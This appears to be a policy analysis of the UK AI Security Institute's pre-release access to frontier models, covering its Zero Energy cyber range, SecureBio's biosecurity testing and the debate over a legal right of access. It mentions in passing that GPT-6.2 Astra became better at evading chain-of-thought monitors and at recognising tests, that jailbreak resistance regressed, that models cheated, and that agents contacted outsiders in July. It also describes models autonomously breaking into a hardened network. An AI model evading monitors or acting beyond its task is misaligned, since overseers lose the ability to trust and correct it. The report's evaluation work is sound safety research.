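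OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers the previous model and lists AISI evaluations of its alignment and of how easily a monitor can catch it misbehaving. This fits the Cabinet Office's statement that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

It is unclear whether AISI received Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, or Google's Gemini 4, before they launched. The December study covers only three OpenAI models, though AISI wrote that it expected to test other companies' models. Their omission is weak evidence that AISI lacked access to them, because ministers refuse to list the models it can use. But the clearest evidence that the October reversal worked comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic was the company that had launched a model without AISI's involvement.

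AISI's four days on Zero Energy ended four days before the launch, with a weekend in between. SecureBio, a private research group that studies biological threats, started much earlier. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and tested several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never exposed to the weakness, but the update restored a layer of protection whose absence the classifiers had hidden. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November.

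SecureBio therefore had time to find a fault, report it and check the fix, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5 in April. Like AISI, SecureBio had no legal right of access to the model.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI planted weaknesses in its earlier cyber ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, states that the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route into such a network by themselves. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design.

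The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, administration and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, and an intruder who takes over one forest does not automatically control the next. The network also has single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on individual machines to detect attacks.

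Each model began on a separate machine with a connection to the network but no username or password for it. Its goal was to take control of the Windows systems in the research forest by recovering the password hash of the main administrator account. A hash is the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password, and an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI gave the models no help beyond stating this goal.

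| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these figures, although the median is a better guide. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but building a network is a different task from breaking into one, and AISI did not measure how long human attackers would need.

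Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to show that the result was not a fluke. If every run had the same chance of success, a model that succeeded less than 78 per cent of the time would have at most about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). In April the best model had completed a much easier range in three of ten attempts.

How the models got in may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A company that has fixed every publicly known flaw is still exposed to an attacker that can do original research for $168.

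AISI had expected the range to last. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing.

### How far the result can be trusted

Zero Energy had automatic defences but nobody watching it. A real company of this kind might have staff who notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and disconnect the affected machines. AISI therefore could not say whether the models would escape detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

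A fault in the range's router also made the task easier than AISI had intended. The models could disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into its outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

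Zorz lists further limits from the technical report. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have helped the models, since their goal was to recover a login secret. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most organisations have. A real network has more places to get lost in but also more ways in, so it could be harder or easier to attack.

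Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI thought the models could do better with bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance, and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its failure does not show that older models are harmless. Internet access was off throughout, so the models could not download tools or, unlike the agents in July, reach outsiders.

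### The "Critical" rating

At launch, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and develop working attacks, at every level of severity, on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out this level for that model.

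AISI judged that its results supported the rating for both Astra models, based on the second route. There is good evidence that the attacks were new, since AISI had planted nothing and the models had to work out techniques themselves. The evidence that the models can carry out an attack from beginning to end is weaker, because the router fault let them skip the first stage. It is also debatable whether the target was truly hardened, given the missing updates and the disabled Windows feature. Still, an independent tester supported the most serious rating OpenAI can give, and OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating a risk that obliges it to restrict its product.

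OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model it launched on the same day. The Sol model AISI tested was the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study does not support the rating for GPT-6.2 Sol.

### What the test changed

OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, after AISI had tested the early version, with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. A version that refuses less is available only to approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor. OpenAI did not say that AISI's findings had led to these measures. Only one working day separated the end of the test from the launch, so the findings could more easily have confirmed a decision than caused one, although OpenAI may have heard results during the test.

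Zero Energy could not show whether the tighter safeguards are good enough, because AISI had switched them off. OpenAI's own results were mixed. Mowshowitz quotes its admission that it had adjusted how both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and he considered the problem only partly solved. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

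The study had a clearer effect on British defenders. When AISI published it, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks and resilience. The NCSC had helped with the range and may have learned the results earlier, but hospitals and small companies had to wait for the announcement.

### What British law provides

Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out on 17 November that giving AISI a right to see models would require legislation. Two years after planning binding rules and a statutory footing for AISI, the Labour government had not introduced either in a way that gave AISI a right to test models.

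Ministers responded to the autumn withholding with diplomacy, and their planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not give AISI access to any model. In practice, the government's position is that access should continue to depend on agreement.

"Statutory footing" is also vague. Parliament could write AISI's existence and duties into law without obliging any company to cooperate with it. It could require companies to give AISI access to models they intend to offer in Britain. Or it could go further and let AISI delay a launch. Most of the dispute is about the second option, a legal right of access, although some of the arguments for it really support the third.

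### Whether a law would have kept access open

The simplest argument for a legal right of access is that companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, even though it got its access back. Newspapers reported the loss and the return 17 days apart, but the loss began before the first report, when Mythos 5.1 launched.

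A British law would not have bound the White House, which was the main cause of that loss. Companies would have faced a legal duty to Britain and a conflicting demand from the US government, which can do them much more damage. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market with one letter. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a comment written soon afterwards, described the export controls as a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

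But the September request was not a command, so a company with a legal duty to AISI could have told officials that it could not comply without a formal order. A legal right of access would therefore have helped against the kind of pressure the White House applied in September, though it would have done little against the kind it applied in June. Each company currently negotiates alone. RUSI makes a similar point about common standards for access across the industry, which would not remove political pressure but would give companies a stronger basis for resisting it.

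A legal right of access would also help when a company simply prefers not to share. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI has refused AISI for this reason, but their interests could change. Other developers may not feel bound by promises that three chief executives made to Rishi Sunak in 2023.

### Whether dependence softens the findings

A tester that needs a company's goodwill to keep testing its models has a reason to soften its findings. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the terms on which AISI can publish are not public.

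AISI's record is good evidence of its independence. Its reports on cheating and on the July incident were unflattering to both companies, and both continued to work with it. Zero Energy is weaker evidence, since AISI agreed with OpenAI's own rating. A better test would be a case where a company rates its model as fairly safe and AISI publicly disagrees before launch.

A legal right of access would remove only some of AISI's dependence on AI companies. AISI would still need a company's engineers to set up special versions of a model and explain how its safeguards work. It would also remain part of a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which may be as strong a reason for tact as the fear of losing access. To remove that pressure, Parliament would have to make AISI independent of ministers and protect its freedom to publish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI benefits from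 being outside both AI superpowers because it can act as an honest broker on technical questions, but that role depends on people believing that it speaks freely.

### Access without the power to stop a release

Some critics of the voluntary system object mainly that a launch can go ahead even after AISI finds a serious flaw, as happened with GPT-5.5. The decisions to hold back a model in 2026 came from the US government in June and OpenAI in September, not from AISI. Young (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release because the model fell short on safety.

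This is a good argument for giving somebody the power to delay releases, but a right of access would not include that power. A company could comply fully, receive an alarming report and launch the model the next day. Giving AISI the power to delay releases would make it a regulator, which ministers promised in 2023 it would not be. Its staff would then have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, as well as what it can do.

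A British ban would also do little about hacking, the danger for which the evidence is strongest. An attacker abroad could use the model against a British hospital while the ban stopped British defenders from using it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a launch when it is convinced of the danger, and AISI can help to convince it, but only if the company is willing to listen.

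A smaller legal change could help. Parliament could require a company to give AISI a working copy of the final safeguards, and enough time to attack them again, before it launches a model that AISI has already broken. Under this rule, the configuration fault with GPT-5.5 would have delayed the launch briefly.

### What companies might stop sharing

The main argument against compulsion is that AISI's most useful access, such as Anthropic's list of known weaknesses, went well beyond what a cautious lawyer would have offered. A company under a legal duty might send the required model on the required date and answer further questions through its lawyers. It might also worry that anything it volunteered could become evidence against it.

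The EU's experience gives this fear some support. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, so a reluctant company can offer little.

Parliament could reduce the problem by keeping testing and enforcement separate. AISI could remain a research body with a legal right to at least the near-final model, a helpful-only version, the safeguards and a fixed number of weeks to test them. Companies could still volunteer more, with protection for what they disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the US Congress for binding rules, so they do not object to legal duties as such, though they may object to duties that differ between countries.

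Defenders of the present system can also point to its results. Voluntary cooperation led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards in 2025, and in November 2026 the company gave AISI an unreleased model with its hacking safeguards off, despite the July incident and the autumn dispute. A rigid law might have given AISI less. The weakness of this argument is that access was deepest when sharing suited the companies. Voluntary cooperation did not secure access to Mythos 5.1, one of the models AISI most needed to see.

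SecureBio's experience supports both sides of the argument over a legal right of access. A private group with no legal power received a version of the model without biological safeguards, and the main problem it found was fixed, which suggests that companies give extensive access to testers they find useful. It also means that OpenAI has alternatives to AISI and could drop a tester it found too troublesome without giving up outside testing.

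### Britain's hold over American companies

A legal right of access would be only as strong as the penalty for denying it. OpenAI and Anthropic build and run their models in the United States. If they ignored AISI, Britain could fine them or keep the model off the British market. Keeping it off the market would hurt British businesses, and the government's own projects with both companies, at least as much as it would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic.

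The US government can offer AI companies more than Britain can, and can also threaten them with more. RUSI notes that contracts with American security agencies are lucrative, and that a reputation as a trusted partner can bring further business. Companies would therefore have reasons to give the US government early access even if nobody required it. Britain has smaller contracts to offer and no comparable export controls to use as a threat.

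Still, a legal right of access could work even if Britain lacked the power to make a company abandon a launch. The law would only have to make granting a few weeks' access easier than refusing, and the two companies have already shown that the burden is tolerable. Breaking a law would also attract more attention from customers, investors and courts than refusing a voluntary request. The main limit is the US government. If it forbade a company to share a model, no plausible British penalty would outweigh the American one.

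### The EU's powers and ENISA's wait

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a legal right of access to AI models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can request information and documents about general-purpose AI models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with President Trump's June order, under which access depends on a classified threshold.

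These powers did not give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, early access to the most dangerous models. It began testing Mythos 5 three months after the launch, whereas AISI, which had no legal power, had tested early versions before the launch.

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. The AI Office holds the powers, not ENISA, and the American export controls interrupted everyone's access in June, so ENISA's long wait is not evidence that the AI Office tried to use its powers and failed. The wait does show that a legal power may do little to help an agency that does not hold it, or that needs a model sooner than a formal procedure can deliver one. A British law would have to name AISI as the holder of the right and explicitly cover the weeks before release.

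AISI also had a large technical staff, a working relationship with both companies and tests that the companies found useful, none of which a law could have created quickly. Europe's experience suggests that a legal right of access would be better at protecting these advantages than at replacing them.

### Work beyond the leading companies

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, do not think AISI should wait for Parliament or Washington to act. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but want it to do more work that does not depend on early access. AISI also faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

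Cavanaugh and Camilleri first propose that AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for their customers. The industry employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government, an interested party, has estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent testers use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to fund Inspect until it becomes the industry standard, so that new firms do not have to build their own tools.

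AISI could also help set the standard that operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services should demand of the firms that check their AI systems. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify firms that met the standard. This would take AISI beyond its present role as a research body, so ministers would have to widen its remit.

Another proposal is for AISI to lead research on neglected problems, working with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. One problem is verification, or how to check claims about an AI system. Another is how to reliably identify AI agents and trace their actions, which would have helped the people whom AISI's agents approached in July.

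Much of this is worth doing whatever happens to AISI's access. A hospital choosing an AI system needs to know whether the system will work safely there, which an early test of the underlying model cannot show. RUSI likewise warns against treating access before release as better simply because it is exclusive, since tests at that stage provide only limited evidence of how a model will perform in real use.

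However, the proposals are a poor substitute for early access in the cases that worry AISI most. Inspect can run a test only if the tester already has access to the model, and a certified British firm would have no more right than AISI to demand an unreleased one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. The people best able to advise the assurance industry are often the ones who can build ranges like Zero Energy, which AISI already needs to replace with a harder one.
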